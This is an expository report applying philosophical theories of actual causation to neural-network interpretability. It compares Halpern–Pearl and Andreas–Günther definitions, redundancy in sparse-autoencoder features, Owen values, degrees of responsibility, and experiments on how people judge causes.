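In the two-feature example, we can discard the whole record. Nothing then determines whether the output is on, but setting A to 1 guarantees that it is, so A is a cause. B is also a cause, and Andreas and Günther accept the pair as a cause too. In the three-feature example, we keep only the fact that N was on, which leaves the output undetermined until we set A to 1.

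In the backup example with the trigger T, setting A to 1 guarantees the output, so A is a cause. Setting T to 1 alone also guarantees the output, but the second condition requires this to hold even when we also set B to its actual value of 0. T can act only through B, so it does not meet this condition and is not a cause.

This procedure resembles denoising A while holding N on, which also identifies A in the three-feature example, but Andreas and Günther leave the remaining features undetermined instead of setting them to their corrupted values. They also exclude the path through the idle backup by checking the result against the actual values of the other variables.

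They argue that their test avoids a dilemma for every definition that relies on freezing. Suppose that an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. With F for the flip, R and L for the two tracks, and Y for the arrival, the equations are:

R = F, L = NOT F, Y = R OR L

If we hold L at its actual value of 0 and remove the flip, F, the train doesn't arrive, so the flip is a cause of the arrival under both versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Andreas and Günther think this is wrong because the flip made no difference to whether the train arrived. The flip fails their test because no partial record leaves the arrival undetermined. The third condition excludes more realistic switches, in which each track also depends on other factors, such as being in good repair.

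The example of the boulder that makes a hiker duck raises a similar problem. A neural network could have the same structure if one feature excited an unwanted output along one path and suppressed it along another. Freezing the first path and removing the feature would make the output appear, so the feature would count as a cause of the output's absence, even though the output would also have been absent without the feature.

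Andreas and Günther compare five definitions on eight kinds of cases and report that only theirs gives the intuitive verdict on all of them. The other four, which include Lewis's theory and both versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, fail on the switch and boulder cases. This is good evidence that freezing leads to systematic errors, although the result depends on which cases they included and on their own intuitions about them.

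Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, add that freezing can require causally impossible situations. It seems bizarre to suppose that the boulder never fell but was still rolling towards the hiker, and they ask why it is any less bizarre to suppose that Suzy never threw but Billy's accurate throw still missed the bottle. A researcher can produce both kinds of state in a neural network by overwriting activations, so impossibility is a weaker objection there. It is still unclear how to distinguish frozen states that reveal an existing cause from those that create one.

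The verdict that Andreas and Günther reject may also be useful to researchers. Someone tracing how a signal reached the output would want to know that it went from F through R. That description would be misleading only if it added that F was necessary for the output.

Andreas and Günther admit that their test can't distinguish some cases that we judge differently but whose equations have the same structure. Suppose that an inhibitory feature is on, but the feature it would have blocked is off anyway. The output's absence is then overdetermined, just as its presence is in the two-feature example, so the inhibitory feature counts as a cause under their test. Most people would hesitate to call it a cause, because it blocked nothing. Halpern responds to such cases by considering which situations are normal. Andreas and Günther prefer to look for a distinction between events and absences, but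 have not yet built one into their test.

### The choice of variables

Any of these verdicts can depend on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose that the two-feature network contains a component P that is on only when B is on and A is off, and that the output reads from P instead of from B:

P = B AND NOT A, Y = A OR P

A and B determine the output as before. But P was 0 in the clean run, and holding it at 0 while removing A stops the output. Under the 2015 version, A is now the only cause, and B is not part of any cause. Halpern gives an equivalent example with lightning and a dropped match, and regards the change as a merit of the definition. In his view, including such a variable implies that we care whether the fire was due to the lightning.

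This reply is stronger for networks than for forest fires, because a researcher can check whether P exists and whether it was on. An analyst who leaves out a P that exists will mistake preemption for overdetermination. Researchers still have some freedom in choosing variables when these are learned features, since different methods may divide the same activations differently. Halpern accepts that many disagreements about causes are disagreements about the model, and claims only that his formalism makes them explicit.

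Andreas and Günther's test is more sensitive to this choice. Its result for the three-feature example above assumes that N, A and B have separate sources, such as different words in the prompt. If they all copy X and we include X in the model, a record that N was on implies that everything else was on too. Only the empty record then leaves the output undetermined. None of the three features can guarantee the output by itself, so X is the only single cause.

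In the original backup example, without T, the problem is reversed. If we treat X as fixed background, the output stays on whether or not A is on, so A fails just as the railway switch does. If we include X, A passes. Adding or omitting X doesn't change how either version of the Halpern–Pearl definition classifies the features in these examples.

### Continuous activations

All the definitions apply to effects that either occur or don't, whereas a network produces scores, so the analyst has to decide which scores count as the effect occurring. In the earlier additive example, the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" was 4 points, falling to 1 without A, 2 without B and −1 without both. Which features count as causes under the 2015 version depends on the threshold set for this lead.

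| Effect to explain | Causes |
|---|---|
| "Rome" leads | {A, B} |
| "Rome" leads by at least 1.5 | A |
| "Rome" leads by at least 3 | A; B |

At the middle threshold, B isn't part of any cause, although it adds 2 points. The choice of threshold needn't be arbitrary. If the question is why the model answered "Rome", the effect is that "Rome" had the higher score, so the first row applies. The verdicts don't measure how much each feature contributed.

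The analyst also has to decide which alternative values are allowed. A binary feature has only one alternative, but an activation has many. Both versions of the definition require only that some alternative stops the effect. An extreme value might do this along a path that the model doesn't normally use, as when a patch activated a dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' network. Restricting the alternatives to values from the corrupted prompt, or from other ordinary inputs, reduces this risk.

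### The cost of computing causes

To apply the 2015 version, the analyst gives each variable one of three roles: changed, frozen, or free to respond. With n on-off variables, there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, compared with 2ⁿ when testing sets by ablation alone. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small give up to about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations. Halpern introduced the 2015 version partly because it has lower computational complexity than earlier versions, but computer scientists don't expect to find an algorithm for it that is fast in every case.

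*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every minimal cause of a prediction under the 2015 version. The causes are on-off features of the network's input, not its internal activations. The user supplies a causal model of how the input features influence one another.

In one of their examples, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. High expenses are a cause, since changing that feature alone lowers the score to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but its effect appears only when the feature for unsecured exposure is held at its actual value of 0. Otherwise, removing negative cashflow would switch that feature on for this applicant, who would still count as high risk. Holding B at 0 reveals the effect of A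 in the same way in the backup example.

The algorithm avoids testing every combination by leaving the roles of many features open. It calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output across all the ways of filling in those roles. If the prediction stays the same throughout, the algorithm discards all of these combinations. If the prediction changes throughout, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it fixes one more feature's role and repeats the calculation for both options. It enforces minimality by testing smaller candidate sets first and skipping any that contain a cause it has already found.

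Strobel and colleagues tested it on artificial causal models paired with trained networks, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. It finished every run with up to 28 input features, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at that size. A third of the runs timed out at 30 features, and all did at 34. Brute-force search failed from 22 features onwards. Network size made little difference to running time between 96 and 8,160 hidden units, so the main obstacle is the number of variables in the causal model.

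Of the runs that the algorithm completed, 68.7 per cent had more than one minimal cause. A method that stops at the first cause would therefore usually give an incomplete explanation.

The team also tested the shortcut of treating the input features as independent. This means holding every feature fixed except the candidate, as researchers do when they measure only direct effects in a network. In the artificial systems, the shortcut found only 33 per cent of the true minimal causes. Most of its other results changed the prediction but included unnecessary features. In a case study of a network that selects households on food assistance for benefit reviews, the shortcut raised the median number of reported causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of these were spurious according to the team's causal model.

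One advantage of applying the algorithm inside a language model would be that the network's own computations show how its components influence one another. But even GPT-2 small has about five times as many attention heads as the algorithm can reliably handle, and its activations are continuous. Strobel and colleagues extended the range by searching only for causes with at most eight members, which let the algorithm finish almost all runs with up to 38 features. This restricted search was incomplete, since causes of that size made up only 59.4 per cent of those that the unrestricted search found.

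## Whether redundant features are one cause or several

In the two-feature example, the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts A and B as separate causes, while the 2015 version counts only the pair. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, calls the corresponding philosophical positions individualism and collectivism. When two rocks hit a window at once, individualists hold that each throw causes it to shatter, while collectivists hold that only the two throws together do. Individualists can also count the pair as a cause, as Schaffer does, so the two sides disagree only about whether each throw is a cause on its own.

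Lewis thought that intuition would not settle the question. In his 1986 postscripts to *Causation*, he was content to let whichever theory did best on the clear cases decide the unclear ones. But his own theory could support either view. The shattering doesn't depend on either throw alone, which favours collectivism, and Schaffer lists Lewis among those who reached collectivism on theoretical grounds. Yet the postscripts also introduce quasi-dependence. An effect quasi-depends on a cause if it would depend on that cause in most other settings where the same process links them. If we copied the path from A to the output into networks without B, the output would depend on A. Schaffer points out that adding quasi-dependence to the theory leads to individualism.

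### Schaffer's case for counting each one

Schaffer's first argument is that anything that does everything a cause does should count as a cause. Knowing that one accurate rock is coming is enough to predict that the window will break, and mentioning that rock explains why the window broke. If the rock had flown faster, the window would have broken sooner. A court would also blame the person who threw it.

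The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected that prediction and explanation require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, and the first rock cannot do this because the second has already raised the probability to 1. Schaffer replies that preemption refutes this requirement. Suppose a weak thrower's throw makes a strong thrower hold back. The weak throw lowers the chance that the window breaks, but if it does break the window, it is plainly the cause.

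The philosopher Louis Loeb thought different roles called for different answers. If you recall a name just as a friend whispers it, you have still remembered it, so your earlier knowledge must count as a cause by itself. But Loeb found it unclear whether either of two assassins who shoot a victim at once has killed the victim. Schaffer answers that an unclear verdict is not evidence against individualism.

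The part of this argument about manipulation is doubtful for networks, because it relies on small changes to the throw making small changes to the shattering. In the two-feature example, A has only two values, and changing it does nothing while B is on. With continuous activations, changing A might shift the output slightly, but then the redundancy isn't exact. The argument is therefore weakest when the features are exactly redundant.

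Schaffer's second argument is that an event is almost always a cause if an unbroken process connects it to the effect, and both rocks fly all the way into the window. A collectivist can answer that causes almost always make a difference to whether the effect occurs, and neither rock does on its own. Schaffer gives more weight to processes because that rule already fails for preemption, which most theories now handle by checking which process ran to completion.

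This fits the small examples well, since both paths are active in the two-feature example and only A's is active in the backup example. In a language model, though, almost every early component has some path to the output. Schaffer faces a similar problem with a dog baying in the distance during a murder, since a little of the sound reaches the victim. He excludes the dog because the killing would have happened by essentially the same process without it. An analyst would need a comparable way to decide how much a path must contribute to the output before it counts.

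Third, Schaffer asks collectivists what each rock does by itself. If it does nothing, the pair has a power that neither rock has, which is very implausible. If it causes part of the shattering, it is hard to deny that it is a cause, since its contribution was enough to break the window. The saturating neurons described earlier fit the second option, because each adds 8 to the third neuron's input and either 8 is enough to activate it almost fully. A collectivist could still reply that something can be able to produce an effect without producing it, as an idle backup is. Schaffer would have to return to the argument about processes to exclude the backup.

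Schaffer's last argument is that wording affects how many causes people count. They tend to think of nine causes when they hear that nine riflemen shot a prisoner, but of one when they hear that a firing squad shot him. Individualists can explain the second reaction, because speakers often pick out one cause and ignore the rest, as when they mention the squad but not the gunpowder. Schaffer thinks that collectivists have no equally good explanation of the first. Mellor suggests that people are misled because each shot would have been enough alone. Schaffer replies that an idle backup would also have been enough alone, yet nobody is tempted to call it a cause.

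These arguments make individualism the more plausible view of rocks and riflemen. The choice matters less for a network, because individualists and collectivists can agree on the result of every intervention. Other philosophers doubt that the question must have a single answer. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that it can be indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and applies this to symmetric overdetermination. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, denies that there is one causal relation for philosophers to capture. Hitchcock's view seems to suit networks best, because "would produce the output alone" and "makes a difference here" are both precise conditions, and A meets only the first.

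### How the choice of units changes the count

Schaffer uses the example of a large rock flying north into a window to answer philosophers who dismiss overdetermination as an improbable coincidence. The rock's eastern and western halves arrive together, and each is heavy enough to break the glass, so they overdetermine the shattering. If we instead divide the rock into northern and southern halves, the northern half arrives first and preempts the southern half. The rock can therefore be a single cause, two overdetermining causes, or a cause and its backup, depending on how we divide it.

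Interpretability researchers often leave this division to a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of learned directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use this form:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's strength on the current input, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active at once. The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features for one layer of 512 neurons.

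Larger dictionaries tend to split features. In a dictionary of 512 features, the team found one that responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responds to digits. Its predictions closely match those of the second, except that it lowers the scores of digits. Adjacent digits usually form a single unit in the model's input, so one digit unit rarely follows another. The third feature responds to base64 that decodes into ordinary text, often computer code.

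Splitting a feature can change every score in this report, even though the model stays the same. Suppose "Rome" trails "Paris" by 1 point without a certain feature, and the feature adds 4 points to "Rome". Removing the feature changes the answer, so it is a but-for cause. Now suppose a larger dictionary splits it into two features that are active together and add 2 points each. "Rome" still leads by 1 point if we remove either one, so neither is a but-for cause. If we score only which answer wins, the Shapley value falls from 1 for the single feature to 1/2 for each part.

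The parts may instead be active on different inputs, as a feature for digits and a feature for letters would be. Only one is active on any given input, and removing it has the full effect, so the parts are not redundant. But each part's average effect over many inputs is still smaller than that of the undivided feature. If each part is active on half the inputs, an average effect of 1 is split into two average effects of 0.5.

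How the dictionary is trained also affects the count. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). A dictionary trained to reconstruct one layer's activations had 593 features for a single direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output had two. The layer's activations varied most along that direction, yet replacing it had no functional effect after the first position in the text. A large family of similar features may therefore reflect the dictionary's training more than redundancy in the model.

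Splitting also affects the indirect-object task, which is used to study name movers. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that dictionaries for this task in GPT-2 small broke on-off features into many smaller ones with no clear interpretation.

An analyst can also mistake two causes for one. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) describes a dictionary that has to represent two on-off features, A and B. It can learn three features, "A only", "B only" and "both", instead of one direction each for A and B. This is sparser because at most one of the three is on at a time. In the two-feature example, A and B always agree on ordinary inputs, so a sparse dictionary would need only "both". Removing that feature would turn off A and B and stop the output. The analyst would find a but-for cause and not learn that the network contained two sufficient ones.

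Some dictionaries also leave gaps in general features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once the dictionary has a separate feature for that name. Removing the general feature then has no effect on a prompt about Lily. The analyst might conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that Lily is a female name, when the dictionary has stored that fact in the separate feature.

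### When to merge features

Before treating A and B as one feature, an analyst should check that they can replace each other. For every set S of other features, the coalition function should satisfy:

v(S ∪ {A}) = v(S ∪ {B}) = v(S ∪ {A, B})

The first equality requires A and B to have the same effect, but the inputs to an AND gate also meet it. The second requires each to make the other superfluous, which excludes the AND gate. In the three-feature example, all three values are 0 when S is empty and 1 when S contains N, so A and B meet both equalities. N and A do not, because when S contains only B, adding N gives 1 and adding A gives 0.

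These equalities have to hold across varied inputs. To see why, suppose that either of Mueller's two neurons, one for geographical terms and one for political terms, is enough to make the model predict a country's name.

| The prompt mentions | Geography neuron | Politics neuron | Without geography | Without politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivers and elections | on | on | country | country |
| rivers | on | off | no country | country |
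| elections | off | on | country | no country |

An analyst who tests only prompts of the first kind will treat the two neurons as one cause, and will be wrong about the other prompts. Testing more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. If the neurons were interchangeable on 300 randomly chosen prompts of that kind, the analyst could be 95 per cent confident that they differ on less than 1 per cent of such prompts, but would not know whether they differ on prompts that mention only rivers.

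Mueller adds that the choice of output matters, because the two neurons may affect other parts of the model differently. Similarly, merging the base64 features may be reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the model recognises base64, but not for someone studying which character it predicts next.

The analyst should also record which features are active in undisturbed runs. A and B in the backup example satisfy both equalities, because v doesn't show which of them was active. Merging them would hide which was the cause and which was the backup.

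*Interpretability as Compression* instead proposes choosing the dictionary that allows the shortest description of the activations. Having dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts would then be worthwhile only if they shortened the description overall. This is a sensible way to limit splitting, but how compactly features describe activations doesn't establish that they have the same effects.

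### Treating the group as one variable

Geiger and colleagues provide a formal way to merge features through causal abstraction, which replaces a detailed causal model with a simpler one that remains accurate about the interventions it covers. They break this replacement into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Their version of the theory also covers features that share neurons, as learned features usually do.

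In the three-feature example, we first merge A and B into one variable with four values: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The output equation treats the last three alike, so we merge them into the value 1 and let (0, 0) be 0. Calling the new variable G, we get:

Y = N AND G

Setting G to 0 means turning off both A and B, and setting it to 1 means putting them in any of the other three states. The simpler model predicts the output correctly in every case. G is also a but-for cause, as N is, so single ablations no longer miss any cause because of redundancy.

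Grouping A and B into one cause removes them from the model, so it can't predict what happens when only one of them fails. Several mechanisms inside the group would give the same equation for Y. The table assumes that each member fails independently 10 per cent of the time.

| Inside the group | Output after removing A alone | How often the group fails |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are duplicates | on | 1% |
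| B takes over if A fails | on | 1% |
| the group needs both A and B | off | 19% |

Someone who wants to disable the behaviour, or to know how robust it is, therefore needs the detailed model. For duplicates, a useful compromise is to let G be the number of members that are on. The output then requires both N and G ≥ 1. This model predicts that the behaviour survives until the last member is turned off, but it doesn't specify which members are still on.

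### Dividing credit by group with the Owen value

Crediting G, A and B separately would count the same contribution twice. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, avoids this by dividing credit among groups and then among each group's members. It is calculated like the Shapley value, but averages only over orders in which each group's members come back consecutively. With {A, B} as a group and N by itself, this leaves four of the six orders.

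| Order of restoring | Allowed? | Feature that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| N, A, B | yes | A |
| N, B, A | yes | B |
| A, B, N | yes | N |
| B, A, N | yes | N |
| A, N, B | no | N |
| B, N, A | no | N |

N gets 2/4, or 1/2, and A and B get 1/4 each. We can check this by treating the group as a single player, G. N and G are both needed, so they get 1/2 each, and A and B split G's half equally because they are interchangeable. The ordinary Shapley values are 2/3 for N and 1/6 each for A and B. Grouping lowers N's share because both excluded orders put N between A and B, where it completes the combination.

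With k duplicates in the group, N still gets 1/2 and each duplicate gets 1/(2k), as with the scores based on minimal cut sets. Each duplicate's share still shrinks as k grows, so it makes more sense to apply a cut-off to the group's total, which depends only on what happens when whole groups are present or absent. If a larger dictionary splits A into several features that together capture what A did, the total stays the same as long as the analyst puts them all in the same group.

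The result is only as good as the grouping, however.

| Groups | N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {N}, {A, B} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {N, A}, {B} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| {N, B}, {A} | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| {N}, {A}, {B} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Grouping N with A leaves B with no credit, because {N, A} is sufficient and B alone is not. An analyst could easily make this mistake by running a circuit search that returns {N, A} and using that circuit as a group. The Owen value can be calculated for any grouping, so the error won't show up in the calculation. The analyst therefore has to test whether features are interchangeable before dividing the credit.

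## Degrees of responsibility and of causal strength

Degree of responsibility grades each feature by how close it comes to making a difference by itself, so the analyst doesn't have to choose groups first, as the Owen value requires. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), introduce it with an election that Mr B wins against Mr G by 11 votes to 0. Changing one vote doesn't change the result, so no vote is a but-for cause. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts all eleven votes as causes. It also counts each of Mr B's votes as a cause if he wins 6–5, when a single vote seems to matter much more.

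### Counting the changes before a feature matters

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides before one more switch would change the winner, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each of Mr B's votes is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1. If he won 1001–0, each vote would have a degree of 1/501.

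| System | Feature | Changes needed first | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature | A | turn off B | 1/2 |
| Two-feature | B | turn off A | 1/2 |
| Three-feature | N | none | 1 |
| Three-feature | A | turn off B | 1/2 |
| Three-feature | B | turn off A | 1/2 |
| Backup, with trigger T | A | none, with B frozen at 0 | 1 |
| Backup, with trigger T | T | not a cause | 0 |

In an AND gate, both inputs have a degree of 1, so this measure distinguishes joint causes from duplicates, which Shapley values do not.

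A's degree of responsibility in the backup example depends on whether we may freeze B, which means holding it at its actual value of 0. Freezing doesn't count as a change, so if we allow it, k = 0 and A's degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest we might rule it out, because in the rock-throwing example it would require Billy's accurate throw to miss. We must then turn off T first, and A's degree falls to 1/2. A degree of 1 seems better for a network because it keeps preemption separate from overdetermination.

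In on-off systems without inhibition, where no feature affects another, a feature's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal cut set that contains it. N has degree 1 because it belongs to {N}, and A has degree 1/2 because it belongs to {A, B}. An analyst who has listed the minimal cut sets can therefore calculate every degree from the list.

### Why the degrees are not shares of credit

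The degrees add up to 1 in the two-feature example, 2 in the three-feature example, 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election. The total varies because the degrees are not shares of a whole. We consider a separate hypothetical situation for each feature, and several features can be decisive at once. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that although the degree lies between 0 and 1, it "does not act like probability at all".

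An analyst therefore can't add the degrees of A and B to find what the pair contributes. In the three-feature example, dividing each degree by the total gives N 1/2 and the duplicates 1/4 each, the same as the Owen value with the right groups. But this division also erases the distinction between AND and OR gates that made the measure useful, because it turns an AND gate's degrees of 1 and 1 into 1/2 and 1/2, the same as an OR gate's.

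The measure also depends only on the smallest number of changes that would make a feature decisive. Take Y = A OR (B AND C), with all three features on. A is sufficient alone, while B and C are sufficient only together. Turning off B makes A decisive, and turning off A makes both B and C decisive, so all three have a degree of 1/2. The Shapley value gives A 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Chockler and Halpern raise a similar worry about elections. The only voter in a 1–0 win has a degree of 1, and so does each majority voter in a 100–99 win, though responsibility may seem more widely spread in the second case.

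To allow for unequal contributions, they suggest giving each variable a weight. The degree is then the cause's weight divided by the combined weight of the cause and the other variables that have to change first. In their example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses when one person puts 900 pounds on it and another puts 100. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but this seems to be a slip. The porch would have survived without either load, so by their definition each person has a degree of 1, with or without weights. The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds, because each load is enough to break it. The unweighted degrees are then 1/2 each, and the weighted ones are 0.9 and 0.1. In the earlier additive example, where A adds 3 points to the lead of "Rome" and B adds 2, weighting by contribution would give A 3/5 and B 2/5.

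### Should responsibility shrink as duplicates are added?

In an OR gate with k duplicates, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/k, the same as its Shapley value, so a fixed cut-off would again discard all of them once k was large enough. The measure works better in the three-feature example, where N keeps its degree of 1 however many duplicates its partner has, and each duplicate has a degree of 1/k instead of the much smaller Shapley value of 1/(k(k + 1)).

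Still, it is odd that copying A makes it less responsible, when A itself works exactly as before. Chockler and Halpern find the same objection in American tort law, where one wrongdoer's responsibility for an injury doesn't decrease if another also caused it. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

They accept that the law uses a different notion of responsibility, and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for theirs. That name makes the shrinking easy to defend, because a component does become less critical when it has more substitutes. They propose using the measure to check fault tolerance. If three components each have a degree of 1/3 and no component has a higher one, the system survives any two failures. The highest degree determines how many failures the system can survive. In the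 three-feature example, A and B each have a degree of 1/2, but the system can't survive the loss of N.

This reply works for someone who wants to know how hard a behaviour is to remove, but someone who wants to know what A can do needs a test of sufficiency.

The measure can also describe redundancy between an OR gate and an AND gate. If a behaviour needs any t of n features and all n are on, each feature has a degree of 1/(n − t + 1). In the group of six neurons where any one can be removed without losing the behaviour, the behaviour could, on this model, need as many as five neurons, giving each a degree of 1/2, or as few as one, giving each 1/6. Removing neurons in pairs, then in threes, would narrow down how many are needed.

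All of this assumes that the analyst knows how the components are connected. A companion measure, the degree of blame, allows for uncertainty. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) defines it as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considers possible. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an analyst who thought it equally likely that B was A's duplicate or its idle backup could average A's degrees of responsibility in the two cases, 1/2 and 1, and give A a degree of blame of 3/4.

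### Responsibility scores for classifiers

Researchers already use degrees of responsibility to explain classifiers, though mostly for input features. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that receives the four on-off values (1, 0, 0, 1) and returns the label 0. Changing the first value alone changes the label, so that value scores 1. Changing the second value changes the label only if the third and fourth change as well. If no smaller set of extra changes would be enough, the second value scores 1/3.

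Bertossi connects this score to an older method for finding faults in machines. In one example, a circuit should compute (a AND b) OR c. Inputs a and c are on and b is off, so the output should be on, but it is off. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make this observation possible, and a minimal diagnosis contains no smaller diagnosis. The OR gate is a minimal diagnosis by itself. The AND gate isn't in any minimal diagnosis, because c should have turned the output on even if the AND gate had failed.

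To explain a classifier's label, Bertossi treats the label as a fault and each input value as a part that might be abnormal. A minimal diagnosis is a minimal set of input values whose change would reverse the label. An input value is an actual cause if it belongs to at least one minimal diagnosis, and its score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such diagnosis. When every feature is on, as in the two- and three-feature examples, the minimal diagnoses are again the minimal cut sets.

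Algorithms for diagnosis can also calculate responsibility, and the analyst needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. But the score describes one input at a time, and Bertossi notes that computing it is intractable even when all features are binary. The paper's examples are small circuits and a database, so they don't show how well the method would work on features inside a large network.

### Weighing necessity against sufficiency

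Degree of responsibility takes no account of how usual a cause is, but people do. They say that a dropped match caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose a formula for how strongly people will judge that C caused an effect:

strength of C = P(C = 0) × necessity + P(C = 1) × sufficiency

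P(C = 1) represents how normal C is. Necessity is 1 if switching off C would have stopped the effect, with the other causes held at their actual values, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that the effect occurs when C is on and the other causes vary. The idea is that when people imagine alternatives to what happened, they tend to imagine normal ones. When they imagine C off, they check whether the effect disappears. When they imagine C on, they check whether the effect would still have occurred if the other causes had been different.

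In the two-feature example, which is an OR gate, A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so its strength is P(A = 1). In an AND gate, A has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of P(B = 1), so its strength is 1 − P(A) + P(A)P(B). Normality therefore has opposite effects on A's strength in the two gates. If P(B) is 0.5 and P(A) rises from 0.1 to 0.9, A's strength rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in the OR gate but falls from 0.95 to 0.55 in the AND gate.

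For the three-feature example, suppose that each feature is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

| Feature | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

N's sufficiency is the probability that at least one duplicate is on, and A's is the probability that N is on. The strengths add up to 11/8, so they aren't shares of credit either.

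Icard and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency only for systems with two causes and leave the general case open. As an alternative, they mention Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which considers only cases where both the feature and the effect are absent. With two causes this gives the same results, but in the three-feature example A's sufficiency falls to 1/3 and its strength to 1/6.

The choice of definition matters more as duplicates are added. With ten duplicates instead of two, each one's strength is still 1/4 under the first definition but only about 0.001 under Pearl's. The first definition seems to address the complaint about shrinking, but it also assigns strength to an idle feature whenever the other features would have produced the output anyway, which is a worse fault. With ten duplicates, an idle feature that is on half the time has a strength of almost exactly 1/4 under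 the first definition and 0 under Pearl's. An analyst who uses the first definition therefore has to exclude idle features beforehand.

In the backup example, A has a strength of 1 if we freeze B. If we let B respond, A's strength is only P(A), as in the two-feature example.

### What people say when either cause is enough

The formula unexpectedly predicts that, in OR gates, people will judge an abnormal cause to be less of a cause than a normal one. Icard and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 480 online participants. Each participant read one version of one of four short stories. In one story, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. The versions differed in whether the detector needed one person or two, and in whether Billy was breaking the rules by being there. Participants then rated how far they agreed that Billy had caused the detector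 to go off, from 1 to 7. The second experiment used improbable events instead of broken rules. After excluding people who had misunderstood the story, the team had 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

| What made the cause abnormal | Both needed: normal | Both needed: abnormal | Either enough: normal | Either enough: abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaking a rule | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
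| being improbable | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The reversal appeared in both experiments. The idea that people call someone a cause because they blame them doesn't easily explain it, since the rule-breaker got the lower rating when either person was enough. In the formula, the strength of one sufficient cause doesn't depend on the normality of the other. An earlier experiment also agrees with this, because when either person could set off the detector, participants rated Suzy the same whether or not Billy was breaking a rule.

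These results support the direction of the formula's predictions more than its exact values. Icard and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments didn't test whether people really imagine random alternatives. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) later tested another prediction, that the effect of one factor's abnormality depends on how abnormal the other factor is. The study used moral norms with 1,000 participants and norms of proper functioning with 3,000.

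### A rival measure based on correlation

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, agree that people imagine alternatives, but think that people judge how strongly the cause and the effect go together across those alternatives. The measure comes from Quillien (2020), and in simple cases it equals the correlation between cause and effect. They add that people imagine situations close to what actually happened. A person keeps a variable's actual value with probability s, and otherwise draws a new value according to how likely each possible value is. The value s = 0.73 fitted their new experiments best.

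If we set s to 0 and let each feature be on half the time, the correlation with the output is 0.58 for A and B in the two-feature example. In the three-feature example it is 0.77 for N and 0.26 for each duplicate. The three measures diverge sharply as we add duplicates to a plain OR gate:

| Number of duplicates | Degree of responsibility | Necessity–sufficiency strength | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
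| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Correlation falls fastest because the output is nearly always on when there are many duplicates, whatever A does.

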